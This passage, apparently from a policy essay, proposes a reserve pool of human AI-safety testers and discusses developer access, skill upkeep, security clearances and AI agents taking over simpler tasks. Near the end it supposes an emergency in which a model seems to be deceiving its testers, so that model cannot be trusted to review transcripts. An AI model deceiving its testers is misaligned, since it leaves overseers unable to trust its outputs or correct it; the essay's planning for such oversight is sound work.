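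Developers may refuse access even after signing an agreement, particularly if a test could delay a valuable product. The audit law Amodei has proposed would be the strongest remedy. Without such a law, the pool should have enough work that doesn't need a developer's permission, such as testing public models, preparing questions and drafting rules. A developer that won't admit outsiders might still agree to run the pool's tests itself and return the transcripts. The transcripts would be weaker evidence than outside testing, because the developer controls the settings, but reservists could check the answers.

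Skills also go out of date. Outside experts keep theirs current by working on AI every day, which is one of the plan's arguments for leaving them in their jobs. A bank's software engineer who last ran a safety test a year ago doesn't have that advantage. The twice-yearly practice should use the newest public model and the current software, and anyone who misses two sessions in a row should repeat the training before a call-up. Clearances can lapse too, and contractors need a new one after more than 24 months without access to classified information.

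The hardest objection to answer is that AI will do the simpler tasks by the time anyone calls up the pool. Agents already write test software, label data and run alignment experiments cheaply, so a pool of several hundred task staff would probably be a waste. This is why the pool above has only 40, and that number may need to fall. Every six months, the organisers should give each brief to a good AI agent and compare its work with the reservists'. If the agent does as well, including on the planted mistakes, the reservists should learn to check its work instead of doing the task themselves.

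The reserve pool shouldn't shrink to zero yet. If an emergency begins because a model seems to be deceiving its testers, nobody would want that model or a close relative to read the transcripts. An older model might be safer but miss more. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, warns that if governments and employers assume permanent automation is close, training and careers could collapse and leave too few people for essential work. Price is writing about society in general, but AI safety has the same problem on a small scale, since some of the people who check transcripts this year could be research leads in five years. The pool's organizers should therefore offer their best task staff a place on a research project between emergencies, even if an agent could do their current work.
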